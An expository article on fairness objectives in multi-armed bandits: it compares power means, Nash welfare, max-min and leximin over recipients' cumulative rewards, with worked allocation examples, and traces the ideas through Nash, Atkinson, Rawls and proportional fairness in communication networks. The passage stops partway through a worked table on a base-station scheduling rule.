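# Fairness objectives for allocating repeated choices: L^p norms and max-min criteria over cumulative rewards

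## Repeated choices and the totals they leave

A hospital that tries several treatments on a stream of patients, or a website that picks an article for each visitor, makes the same kind of choice repeatedly without knowing at first how good the options are. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. The usual goal is to maximise the total reward. But each reward benefits someone, and a large total can be divided very unevenly. Under a fairness objective, the decision maker instead maximises some function of all the recipients' individual totals, such as the smallest one or a power mean (one of a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean and, at one extreme, the minimum).

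### A platform with new workers

Ozbay and Kamble (2020), in *Maximal Objectives in the Multi-armed Bandit with Applications*, use the example of a labour platform with k new workers and T jobs on which to try them out. The example motivates their own goal of maximizing the largest total reward from any single worker. After each job the client leaves a rating between 0 and 1. Each worker is an arm, giving that worker a job is a pull, the rating is the reward, and T is the horizon. Worker i has a mean reward μ_i, which the platform does not know. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the basic model, in which every reward is an independent draw from a distribution that belongs to the arm and stays the same in all T rounds. Ozbay and Kamble concede that this may be unreasonable for a worker who receives a very long run of training jobs, since skill does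 not keep growing at a constant rate.

The platform sees only the rating of the worker who did the job, which is called bandit feedback. An investor who buys one stock each morning has full feedback, because the prices of all the other stocks are public by evening. Some cases lie in between. A shop that makes a sale learns that the customer would also have bought at any lower price, but learns nothing about higher prices.

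Bandit feedback creates the field's central difficulty. If the platform gives every job to the first worker who does well (exploitation), it never finds out whether someone else is better, but if it spreads the jobs around to find out (exploration), many go to worse workers. Full feedback removes this conflict because what the platform observes no longer depends on what it chose.

Regret measures how much the ignorance costs. Write μ* for the highest mean reward and a_t for the arm pulled in round t. The regret summed over the horizon is then

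R(T) = μ*·T − (μ_{a_1} + μ_{a_2} + … + μ_{a_T}).

If worker A has mean 0.8, worker B has mean 0.6, and the platform gives B 30 of 100 jobs, the regret is 30 × 0.2 = 6, or 0.06 per round. Some papers report the sum and others, including Cassel, Mannor and Zeevi's *A General Framework for Bandit Problems Beyond Cumulative Objectives*, report the average, so a bound of log T in one paper is the same as log T / T in another. A policy (a rule for choosing the next arm from what has happened so far) counts as learning if its regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows. Regret is calculated from the means of the chosen arms rather than the ratings they happened to produce, so a run of bad luck with the best worker does not increase it.

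### Two standard policies

Explore-then-commit, which the textbooks also call explore-first, has three steps:

1. Pull every arm N times.
2. Compute each arm's average reward.
3. Pull the arm with the highest average in all remaining rounds.

After N pulls, an arm's average is very probably within about √(log T / N) of its true mean. Committing to the wrong arm therefore adds at most about T·√(log T / N) to the summed regret over the rest of the horizon, while exploration adds at most kN. A larger N increases the regret from exploring and reduces the regret from a mistake. The two balance when N is of order (T/k)^(2/3)·(log T)^(1/3), which gives a summed regret of order T^(2/3)·(k log T)^(1/3).

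The upper confidence bound policy, UCB for short, never separates exploring from exploiting:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. Before each later round, give each arm a score: its average reward so far plus √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the policy has pulled it.
3. Pull the arm with the highest score.

An arm can score high because its average is high or because its mean is still uncertain, and either is a reason to pull it. Each pull shrinks the arm's bonus. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best can therefore have the highest score only while twice its bonus is at least Δ, which limits it to at most about 8 log T / Δ² pulls. From this, Slivkins derives a summed regret of order √(kT log T) whatever the means are, and shows that regret grows only like log T when the gaps stay fixed. For T = 10,000 and two arms, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 460 for explore-then-commit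 and about 100 for UCB.

Neither UCB rate can be improved much. Every policy has summed regret of at least order √(kT) on some set of arms. For fixed gaps, Lai and Robbins proved the first lower bound of order log T in 1985, in the paper that introduced the upper confidence bound, according to the memorial article *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024).

If two workers both earn a rating of exactly 1 on every job, UCB gives them jobs in turn, and each ends with a total of T/2. A platform that commits to one of them at the start leaves that worker with T and the other with nothing. Ordinary regret is zero in both cases. Ozbay and Kamble use this example to show how badly UCB does at their goal of producing one large total. Someone who cares about the worse-off worker would prefer UCB's even split.

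### Fair to whom

Applying a fairness objective first requires deciding whose rewards to count. On the platform, the natural recipients are the workers. The reward vector then has k entries, one total per arm. Each pull gives a job to one worker and adds only to that worker's total, so the workers compete for jobs.

In other settings, one pull rewards several people at once. Hossain, Micha and Shah, in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the examples of a company whose decisions affect all its employees and a conference deciding how to review papers. They also describe a case with ten people and two arms. Four people get 1 from the first arm and 0 from the second, and the other six get the reverse. A policy that maximises the total reward always pulls the second arm, which yields 6T over T pulls but gives the four nothing. Pulling the first arm 40% of the time gives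 each of the four 0.4T and each of the six 0.6T, for a total of 5.2T. An even split gives everyone 0.5T, for a total of 5T. The vector of totals here has one entry per person, because the people receive the rewards, not the arms.

In a clinical trial, each round gives one treatment to a new patient. In *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) treat the T patients as the recipients, so the vector has T entries and each entry depends on a single pull. They want to prevent a high average achieved through careless testing on the earliest patients. They observe that most earlier work on fair bandits sought fairness for the arms.

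The same sequence of pulls can be fair by one of these lists and unfair by another. In the earlier example of workers A (mean 0.8) and B (mean 0.6) with 100 jobs, we now suppose that each job serves a different client. All figures are expected values.

| How the platform assigns the jobs | Grand total | Totals of A and B | Rewards of the 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every job to A | 80 | 80 and 0 | 0.8 for everyone |
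| A and B take turns | 70 | 40 and 30 | 0.8 for 50 clients, 0.6 for 50 |
| A coin toss for each job | 70 | 40 and 30 | 0.7 for everyone |

Giving every job to A treats the clients perfectly equally and leaves B with nothing. Sharing the work helps B at the clients' expense.

Fairness to an arm makes sense when the arm is a person or a business that gains by being chosen. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, mention a factory robot that selects a worker to deliver a part. *Achieving Fairness in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019) adds local businesses that need visibility online, and crowdworkers who will not take part unless the platform guarantees them some tasks beforehand. That last guarantee is partly in the platform's own interest. Both papers guarantee a share of the pulls rather than a total reward. A worker whose mean reward is half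 another's needs twice as many jobs to reach the same total.

Fairness to the arm makes no sense when the arm is a drug or a price. If a hospital drops an ineffective drug, only the manufacturer might have a complaint. Hossain and colleagues call their arms "inanimate" for this reason and consider fairness only to the people whom the arms affect. Some cases are less clear. A headline on a news site is an inanimate option to readers, but the journalist behind it may depend on clicks for income.

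All three lists record only outcomes. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, object that people also care about having a say. They give the example of a woman who left court angry even though her traffic case was dismissed, because the judge had never heard her argument. No function of the rewards can capture that complaint, so they base their own objective on each person's share in the decision.

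### Equal in expectation, unequal in fact

Suppose two workers have the same mean μ, and the platform tosses one coin at the start and gives all T jobs to the winner. Each worker's expected total is μT/2, but one worker always ends with about μT and the other with nothing. Measuring fairness by the minimum therefore gives different results depending on whether the expectation is taken before or after the minimum. The minimum of the two expected totals is μT/2, while the expected value of the minimum is zero. The geometric mean gives the same two values. For any concave function, the kind that rewards balance, the expected value of the function is at most the function of the expected values.

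In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that only applying the function to the expected totals properly guarantees fairness, and they criticise earlier work for maximising the function's expected value instead. The coin toss counts against their view, because their measure rates it as highly as strictly alternating the jobs, and workers who live on their earnings would be unlikely to agree.

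Realised rewards are also a poor basis for the geometric mean when each recipient gets only one draw, because a single reward of zero makes the whole mean zero. If 100 patients all receive a treatment that succeeds 90% of the time, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, the chance that none of them fails is about one in 38,000. Barman and colleagues call regret on realised rewards "an unreasonable metric", because even a policy that always picks the best arm can score near the worst possible. They instead apply the geometric mean to each patient's expected reward. They also examine an intermediate version, which removes the randomness in the rewards but keeps the randomness in which arms the policy pulls. They prove that regret under this version is at least as high as regret on expected rewards and no higher than regret on realised rewards.

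So the better choice depends on how many rounds each recipient has. A worker with hundreds of jobs gets close to the mean reward per job, and most of the remaining gap between expected and realised totals comes from the policy's own randomness. That part of the gap is avoidable. If a fresh coin toss assigns each of 100 jobs to one of two workers, each worker usually gets between about 45 and 55 jobs, whereas a single toss for all 100 gives each worker either 100 or none. A patient treated once has no later rounds in which luck could even out, so a policy can control little beyond the expected reward.

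### Why the past changes the value of a pull

When the goal is to maximize the grand total of rewards, a pull of arm i is worth μ_i in every round. The best plan is therefore simple for a decision maker who knows the means. Planners can also use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last round and adds the reward of each step to the value of what follows. This method requires the Markov property, which means that the present state contains everything that matters for the future. Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* that this property no longer holds when the objective is a non-linear function of summed rewards.

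Siddique and colleagues illustrate this with their objective, the generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the totals from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones more weight. With two recipients, the smaller total has weight w₁ and the larger has weight w₂, where w₁ > w₂. Suppose the totals are (10, 2) and one unit is left to give. Giving it to the second recipient yields 3w₁ + 10w₂, and giving it to the first yields 2w₁ + 11w₂, so the second should get it, by a margin of w₁ − w₂. If the totals are (2, 10) and nothing else changes, the first should get it.

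When chance affects rewards, a policy that ignores the totals can perform very badly. In an example from *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a random early event affects who has received what, and a later choice can make up the difference. A policy that tracks accumulated rewards makes that choice and reaches an expected Nash welfare (the product or geometric mean of the rewards) of 1. The expected welfare of policies that do not track them shrinks towards 0 as the number of recipients grows.

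The standard remedy is to add the running totals to the description of the situation and credit each pull with the increase in welfare it causes. These increases add up to the final welfare, so dynamic programming works again. Strictly speaking, this maximises expected welfare, a goal that Siddique and colleagues had rejected, although they present it as equivalent to maximising the welfare of the expected totals. The two goals coincide when the totals are certain but can differ when they are not, as with the coin toss. The remedy also takes a lot of computation. With rewards of 0 or 1 and 100 rounds, two recipients can have 5,151 different pairs of totals, and ten workers can have about 47 trillion combinations.

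Regret also needs a new benchmark. Cassel and colleagues, who study measures of risk, stress that once the objective is no longer a sum of rewards, even a decision maker with full knowledge need not stick to one arm. If the platform wants to make the smallest total as large as possible, it should split the jobs. With means of 0.8 and 0.6, it should give A about 43 of every 100 jobs and B about 57, so that each earns about 0.34T. UCB gives B a number of jobs that grows only like log T, so its ordinary regret per round goes to zero, but its shortfall on the minimum total approaches about 0.34 per round.

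## 1950 to 1971: what the sum, the power means and the minimum favour

A platform that knows every worker's mean reward must still decide how to divide the jobs, and the best division depends on the function it applies to the workers' total rewards. The usual functions predate research on fair bandits. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) derived a solution that maximises the product of two people's gains. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson published a measure of income inequality with a single parameter. Raising it moves the underlying objective from the sum through the product towards the minimum. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defence of putting the worst-off first in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

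### Nash's bargain

Nash asked what deal two rational people should expect to reach when either can refuse. He measured each person's gain in utility, a number for how much the person wants an outcome. A person's choices between gambles determine these numbers except for the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Nash set each person's zero at the outcome with no deal and left the units arbitrary.

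He then imposed three conditions. The two people never settle for a deal if another would be better for both. If they lose some options but can still make the deal they would have chosen, they make it. If the possible deals look the same from both sides, both people gain equally, which expresses equal skill at bargaining. Only one rule meets all of these conditions, namely to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. The proof is short:

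1. Take the deal with the largest product and rescale each person's utility so that both gain exactly 1 from it.
2. No available deal now has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the deal (1, 1), with most of the weight on (1, 1), would have a product above 1.
3. Enlarge the set of deals to a symmetric square that lies below the line where the gains add up to 2. In this square, (1, 1) is the only deal that treats both people equally and that they cannot both improve on, so they choose it.
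4. Return to the original, smaller set. It still contains (1, 1), so they still choose it.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. In the solution, Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack, the gains would be 14 and 4. The sum would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56. The unit of Jack's utilities is arbitrary, so we can triple them all. The ball is then worth 3 to Jack, and handing it over gives the larger sum. The product triples for every deal, so the ranking by product stays the same.

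Nash's bargaining theory describes people who can each refuse a deal. Workers on a platform do not negotiate over who gets the next job, so using the product of their utilities to measure their welfare needs a separate argument.

### Atkinson's parameter and Rawls's worst-off

Atkinson's measure of inequality is based on the "equally distributed equivalent", the income that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The further this income lies below the average, the greater the inequality. The gap depends on a parameter that *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes as the judge's relative inequality aversion and compares to a gambler's aversion to risk. In terms of the exponent p used here, this aversion is 1 − p and the equally distributed equivalent is the p-mean.

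Two workers with totals of 120 and 60 have an average of 90. A judge with p = −1 considers this as good as 80 each, and so would give up 11% of the combined total to make the two equal. With p = 0, the equivalent is about 85 each, and the judge would give up about 6%.

Economists often explain the parameter p with a leaky bucket. Suppose we take one unit from someone and give it to a person who has half as much, but some is lost on the way. If the transfer is small, the judge approves when at least 2^(p−1) of the unit arrives. That is the whole unit at p = 1, about 71% of it at p = 1/2, half at p = 0 and a quarter at p = −1.

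In a tribute written after Atkinson's death, Aaberge and sixteen colleagues (2017) credit his paper with radically changing how economists think about measuring inequality. They add that he would have pointed out that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently put forward similar ideas. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies* that both men connected rankings of welfare to the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. If two distributions have the same total and the first one's curve never lies below the second's, every power mean with an exponent up to 1 ranks the first at least as high. The choice of exponent matters when the curves cross. The curves for the rewards (1, 5, 6) and (2, 2, 8) cross because the poorest recipient gets more in the second, but the poorest two together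 get more in the first. At p = 1/2 the first vector ranks higher. At p = 0 the second does, because its product is 32 and the other's is 30.

Rawls argued that inequalities in income and opportunity are justified only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. He thought people would agree to this if they had to choose principles without knowing their own place in society. In the bandit literature, the max-min objective is named after him. The name fits only loosely, because Rawls was concerned with a society's basic institutions, not with whether an algorithm should maximise the smallest of k totals, and he gave equal liberties priority over his principle about the worst-off.

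### The power means and their axioms

For recipients with non-negative rewards x_1, …, x_m, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((x_1^p + … + x_m^p) / m)^(1/p).

At p = 0 the formula breaks down, and its limit, the geometric mean, takes its place. The other two limits are the minimum, as p goes to minus infinity, and the maximum, as p goes to infinity. Endriss's *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010) compare the rewards (2, 6) and (4, 4), which have the same sum but different products. The whole family gives these values:

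| Exponent p | −∞ | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards 2 and 6 | 2 | 3 | 3.46 | 3.73 | 4 | 4.47 | 6 |
| Rewards 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The power mean of unequal rewards increases with p. For p above 0, the L^p norm is the power mean without the division by m, the number of recipients, so the two rank rewards the same way when m is fixed. Network engineers later introduced α-fairness, which gives the same rankings using a different parameter.

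Many other functions would also interpolate between the sum and the minimum. The argument for this family is axiomatic, and Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, sets it out. Besides requiring that more is better and that small changes have small effects, it uses these conditions:

- Symmetry: swapping two recipients' rewards does not change the value.
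- Independence of unconcerned recipients: someone who gets the same reward under two options has no influence on which option ranks higher.
- Scale invariance: multiplying everyone's reward by the same positive number, as when dollars become cents, does not change the ranking.

With three or more recipients, independence forces the ranking to follow a sum f(x_1) + … + f(x_m), with one term per person. Scale invariance then restricts f to powers and the logarithm. Cousins fixes the units by also requiring that doubling every reward doubles the value and that the value is 1 when everyone has 1. Only the power means satisfy all these conditions.

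None of this rules out large exponents. The Pigou-Dalton transfer principle does, by requiring that welfare should not fall when a better-off recipient gives part of the difference to a worse-off one. When x_i rises by a small amount, M_p rises in proportion to x_i^(p−1), with a positive factor that is the same for all recipients. Moving a little from someone with b to someone with a smaller amount a therefore changes the mean in proportion to

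a^(p−1) − b^(p−1).

For p below 1 this is positive, so the transfer raises the mean. At p = 1 it is zero, and for p above 1 the transfer lowers the mean. In the table, replacing (2, 6) with (4, 4) raises the mean at every exponent below 1 and lowers it from 4.47 to 4 at p = 2.

Whether the sum and the minimum satisfy the principle depends on how strictly it is worded. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) requires every such transfer to increase welfare, which excludes the sum (p = 1). The minimum also fails this strict version, because a transfer between two people who are both above the minimum leaves it unchanged. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) accepts both endpoints as limits of functions that satisfy the axioms. That is reasonable for the minimum, but it is a weak reason to call the sum fair, since these transfers leave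 the sum unchanged.

### How the best division depends on the exponent

Now let the recipients be the arms. If arm i has a known mean μ_i and gets n_i of the T pulls, its expected total is μ_i n_i. For p below 1 and different from 0, maximising the p-mean of these totals is equivalent to maximising

(1/p) · ((μ_1 n_1)^p + … + (μ_k n_k)^p), subject to n_1 + … + n_k = T.

The factor 1/p takes care of negative exponents, for which a smaller sum of powers means a larger mean. Treating pulls as divisible, one more pull of arm i adds about μ_i^p · n_i^(p−1). At the best division this quantity is the same for every arm, because otherwise moving a pull from an arm with a lower value to one with a higher value would be an improvement. Solving for n_i gives

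n_i proportional to μ_i^(p/(1−p)), and totals proportional to μ_i^(1/(1−p)).

The objective is concave, so this point is the maximum. Using logarithms in place of powers gives the same formula at p = 0. As p goes to minus infinity, the exponent p/(1−p) goes to −1, so in the limit each arm's pulls are inversely proportional to its mean and all the totals are equal.

Suppose worker A has a mean of 0.8, worker B has a mean of 0.4, and there are 300 jobs:

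| Objective | Jobs for A and B | Totals of A and B | Grand total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | 300 and 0 | 240 and 0 | 240 |
| p = 1/2 | 200 and 100 | 160 and 40 | 200 |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 150 and 150 | 120 and 60 | 180 |
| p = −1 | about 124 and 176 | about 99 and 70 | about 170 |
| Max-min | 100 and 200 | 80 and 80 | 160 |

We can check the second row by comparing what another job would add to the objective. It would add 0.8/√160 if it went to A and 0.4/√40 if it went to B, both about 0.063.

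The better worker gets more jobs when the exponent is between 0 and 1, and the worse worker gets more when it is below 0. At exactly 0, which corresponds to maximising the Nash welfare of the workers' expected totals, everyone gets the same number of jobs whatever the means are. The platform can then assign jobs in turn and ignore the ratings. At every other exponent up to 1, the best division depends on the means, so the platform has to estimate them.

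With an exponent above 1, the objective is convex, so giving all the pulls to the arm with the highest mean maximises it. When the means are known, this also maximises the sum, but if several arms tie for the highest mean, splitting the pulls among them maximises only the sum. The two objectives differ more when the means are unknown, because pulls spent testing other arms add nothing to the largest total.

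The formula applies only when each pull rewards one arm. In the earlier example, four of the ten people gain from the first arm and six from the second. If the first arm gets a share s of the pulls, the product of the people's totals is proportional to s^4·(1 − s)^6, which is largest at s = 0.4. The 40% policy therefore maximises Nash welfare, while the even split is the max-min choice. If the recipients are instead the clients, each served once, and they all respond alike, giving everyone the best arm is optimal at every exponent. Fairness among clients becomes a problem only because the decision maker has to learn which arm is best.

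### Rewards and costs

The L^∞ norm is the largest entry of a vector. When the entries are costs, minimising it protects the worst-off by limiting the largest cost anyone bears. When the entries are rewards, maximising it puts everything on one recipient, which Endriss calls "elitist". *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) calls the same limit "fully utilitarian", although "utilitarian" normally refers to the sum. The effect of an L^p objective therefore depends on whether the entries are costs or rewards.

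The transfer principle likewise reverses for costs. Moving cost from a heavily burdened person to a lightly burdened one should not increase the overall harm, and this holds only if p is at least 1. Only the sum (p = 1) counts as fair, in the weak sense, for both rewards and costs.

In *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions*, Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues derive the best division for costs. They consider a stream of jobs spread over several machines, where each job given to machine i adds an average load of L_i. For p above 1, minimising the L^p norm of the machines' total loads gives machine i a share proportional to 1/L_i^(p/(p−1)). This is the same formula as for rewards, with a different range of exponents, because 1/L^(p/(p−1)) equals L^(p/(1−p)).

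If the figures 0.8 and 0.4 are loads on two machines, 300 jobs divide as follows:

| Objective | Jobs for the two machines | Total loads |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the sum (p = 1) | 0 and 300 | 0 and 120 |
| Minimise the L² norm | 60 and 240 | 48 and 96 |
| Minimise the largest load (p = ∞) | 100 and 200 | 80 and 80 |

The last row has the same division as max-min for rewards. The formula would also give 60 and 240 if applied to rewards at p = 2, but that division has the smallest L² norm, so it is the worst choice for maximising the norm.

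*Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) applies the cost version to damaged power grids, where an operator has to cut off part of the supply. Minimising the total outage can leave a small group of customers with most of it, so the paper minimises L^p norms with p above 1 instead. At p = ∞, this minimises the largest individual outage, which the paper connects with Rawls. It calls it an open question why intermediate exponents capture fairness. The reversed transfer principle gives much of the answer. For p above 1, an extra hour without power raises the norm more when the customer has already lost more, so shifting an hour to a customer who has lost less lowers the norm.

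Cousins shows that turning costs into rewards to avoid the reversal, for instance by replacing error rates with accuracies, generally changes the objective, except when one uses the sum or the worst case. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 0 and 0.4 on two groups, and another has 0.25 on both. The second is better by the power mean of the errors with p = 2 (0.25 against about 0.28), but the first is better by the geometric mean of the accuracies (about 0.77 against 0.75). A power mean of the accuracies with a sufficiently negative exponent would rank the second classifier higher, but no exponent reproduces the ranking by errors in every case. Some losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so there is no natural constant to subtract them from.

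### Can one recipient's reward be compared with another's?

Any function that combines several people's totals has to treat one person's units as comparable in some way with another's. Endriss doubts that one person's liking for chocolate can meaningfully exceed someone else's liking for pumpkin pie. Ratings on a platform raise a milder form of the same problem, since clients in one trade may be stricter than clients in another. The same pay may also matter more to a poorer worker.

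The objectives need different comparisons, and Endriss tests them by changing the numbers and checking whether the ranking survives:

| Change to the rewards | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a different constant for each recipient | Same ranking | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply by a different positive constant for each recipient | Can change | Same ranking | Can change |
| Apply one increasing function to everyone's rewards | Can change | Can change | Same ranking |

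The sum requires gains and losses to be comparable across recipients, but not starting points. The minimum requires only a judgement about who is worse off. The product requires no common unit, and under the other axioms it is the only rule with this property, just as the sum is the only rule with the property in the first row. Every power mean keeps its ranking when everyone's unit changes together, but only the product does so when each recipient's unit changes separately. Barman and colleagues list this scale invariance among their reasons for choosing Nash welfare.

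In the two-worker example, suppose B's clients switch to a more generous scale that triples B's ratings, raising B's mean to 1.2. A's share then falls from all 300 jobs to none under the sum, and from 200 to 120 at p = 1/2. It rises from 100 to 180 under max-min and stays at 150 under Nash welfare.

That is an advantage when the units are doubtful but a drawback when they are reliable, because an equal number of jobs leaves B with half of A's total and the product does not reflect why. A platform that pays in money has a common unit and can justify other exponents, but the case for them is much weaker on a platform that has only star ratings from different trades.

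### Where is zero?

Nash welfare avoids the problem of units but depends heavily on the zero point. Suppose B has already earned 100 from earlier work and the platform counts it. Maximising the product of 0.8·n_A and 100 + 0.4·n_B now gives A 275 jobs and B 25, instead of 150 each. Max-min changes less, giving A about 183 jobs and B about 117, so that both end with a total reward of about 147. The sum still gives everything to A. The allocation formula and all the results in the table of five objectives assume that everyone starts from zero.

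Nash had a principled zero point, the outcome without a deal. The closest equivalent for a platform is what each worker would have without the platform. But people can disagree about whether B's earlier earnings should count, and this cannot be settled mathematically. It depends on whether the platform is responsible for the division of these 300 jobs or for how its workers fare overall.

Power means also cause technical problems when values are negative, zero or close to zero. If a treatment's average effect is negative, the power mean may be undefined, so researchers assume that means are non-negative and that harmful treatments have already been screened out. For negative exponents, *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) sets the mean to zero if any reward is zero. Near zero, a small error in one reward can cause a much larger error in the mean. If two recipients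 have rewards of 1 and 0.0001, the geometric mean is 0.01, so mistaking 0.0001 for zero changes the mean by a hundred times the original error. Cousins proves that for losses and p of at least 1, the error in the mean never exceeds the largest error in a single entry.

### Gains above the minimum

Max-min ranks the rewards (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) as equal, although two of the three recipients do much better in the first. It also violates independence of unconcerned recipients. If the first recipient, who has 1 in both vectors, gets 10 more in each, the minimums become 7 and 3, and max-min now prefers the first vector. Endriss uses this example to show how much the independence axiom demands.

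The standard repair is the leximin ordering, which compares the worst-off recipients first, then the second worst-off if those are equal, and so on. Leximin ranks (1, 7, 8) higher, and it satisfies both independence and the transfer principle. No function that assigns a single number to each vector can reproduce the ordering exactly, which is awkward for regret, since regret is a difference between two numbers. Power means can approximate the ordering, however, and *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* identifies leximin as their limit when p goes to minus infinity. For any two given vectors that leximin does not rank as equal, a sufficiently negative p gives the same ranking, and p = −1 is enough in this example.

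When every arm has a positive mean and the arms are the recipients, max-min makes all the totals equal, so leximin changes nothing. Leximin matters if the platform also has a third worker whose mean is 0. The smallest total is then 0 however the jobs are divided, so max-min ranks all divisions equally, including one that gives every job to the third worker. Nash welfare and the power means with negative exponents fail in the same way. Leximin gives the third worker no jobs and the other two workers totals of 80 each.

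Under max-min and leximin, no gain to others, however large, can justify even a small loss to the worst-off. Suppose B's mean is 0.01 instead of 0.4. Both objectives then give B about 296 of the 300 jobs, and each worker ends with a total of about 3. An even split would leave B with 1.5 and A with 120. A defender of max-min can answer that B is not to blame for the low mean, and that the extra 1.5 may matter more to B than the lost 117 does to A. That answer works if the numbers measure something like bare subsistence. It is hard to accept if they are ratings or modest payments, in which case a finite exponent seems better. At p = −1, B still gets about 2.7, nearly as much as under max-min, and A gets about 24.

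## 1997 to 2011: fair sharing in communication networks and its price

A communication network has to redivide its capacity many times a second, and no single computer in it has data on every user's situation. Engineers who wanted such networks to be fair therefore needed a way to rank divisions of capacity. They also needed rules that each sender or base station could follow on its own and that would lead the network to the highest-ranked division.

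### Proportional fairness

In 1997 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a test for dividing capacity. Suppose the users get rates x_1, …, x_n. The division is proportionally fair if, for every other feasible set of rates y_1, …, y_n, the percentage changes add up to zero or less:

(y_1 − x_1)/x_1 + … + (y_n − x_n)/x_n ≤ 0.

When the feasible rates form a convex set, the proportionally fair division maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the rates. It therefore also maximizes their product, so it extends Nash's bargaining solution to n people.

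Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, discuss a network with two bottleneck links. A long connection uses both links, and two short connections use one link each. If each link has a capacity of 1, the objectives divide it as follows:

| Objective | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (p = 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| p = 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
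| Proportional fairness (p = 0) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| p = −1 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Moving from proportional fairness to max-min raises the long connection's rate by 50% and cuts the rate of each of the two short connections by 25%, so the percentage changes sum to zero. Mo and Walrand call the fair division here "a matter of controversy", because the long connection uses twice as much capacity as a short one for every unit it sends. On a single shared link, every exponent below 1 gives equal rates, so this controversy does not arise.

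Kelly, Maulloo and Tan's *Rate control in communication networks* (1998) turned the criterion into a rule for senders. Slides from Princeton University give one version. Each link sets a charge per unit of traffic, which rises as the link fills up. A sender with rate x then adjusts it at a speed proportional to

w − x · (sum of the charges along its route),

where w is a fixed number. The sender thus increases its rate steadily and cuts it in proportion to the charges it meets. It stops adjusting when its rate times the charges equals w. If everyone has the same w, the long connection meets two charges instead of one and settles at half the rate of the short ones. When the charges rise steeply near full capacity, this comes to about 1/3 and 2/3, the proportionally fair rates. The slides also give a function that proves the rates converge from any starting point.

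Kelly's scheme needs routers to report how busy they are. Mo and Walrand wanted to avoid this, so their senders use only what they can measure themselves, such as round-trip delay. They also generalised the goal to α-fairness, which maximises the sum of x_i^(1−α)/(1−α), or the sum of log x_i when α = 1. With α = 1 − p, this ranks rate allocations exactly as the power mean with exponent p does. They prove that the solution approaches the max-min allocation as α grows. Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, credit the family to Atkinson. Mo and Walrand's convergence proof assumes that senders learn about congestion immediately, and they use simulations to study delayed feedback.

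### The scheduler in the base station

Scheduling at a mobile base station is closer to the bandit problem, because in each time slot the station picks one user to send data to, and only that user gains. Unlike in the bandit problem, the reward is known before each choice, since the phones report what rate they could receive.

Always picking the highest rate would starve users with poor reception, as *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms* points out. Qualcomm's High Data Rate system instead picks the user whose current rate is highest relative to that user's own average throughput so far. In the notation of TU Berlin's *Scheduling Algorithms*, user k has current rate R_k and average A_k (written here in place of a barred T), and the station does the following in each slot:

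1. Serve the user with the highest R_k/A_k.
2. Multiply every user's average by 1 − 1/t_c.
3. Add R_k/t_c to the average of the user it served.

The window t_c is typically 100 to 1,000 slots, or about 0.17 to 1.7 seconds in Qualcomm's system, where each slot lasts 1.67 milliseconds.

To see what the rule maximises, consider the product of all K users' averages. If the station serves user k, one slot multiplies the product by

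(1 − 1/t_c)^K · (1 + (R_k/A_k)/(t_c − 1)).

Only the ratio R_k/A_k depends on which user the station serves, so serving the user with the highest ratio gives the largest product, and the largest sum of logarithms, possible in that slot.

Suppose user A is near the station and can receive at a rate of 4 or 8, while user B is far away and can receive at 1 or 2. A short window of t_c = 10 makes the changes visible. The averages start at 3 and 0.5, with a product of 1.50:

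| Slot | Rates of A and B | Ratios of A and B | Served | New averages | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 1 | 2.67 and 2.00 | A | 3.50 and 0.45 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4 and 1 | 1.14 and 2.22 | B | 3.15 and 0.51 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 2.54 and 3.96 | B | 2.84 and 0.65 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 8 and 1 | 2.82 and 1.53 | A | 3.35 and 0.59 | 1.97 |

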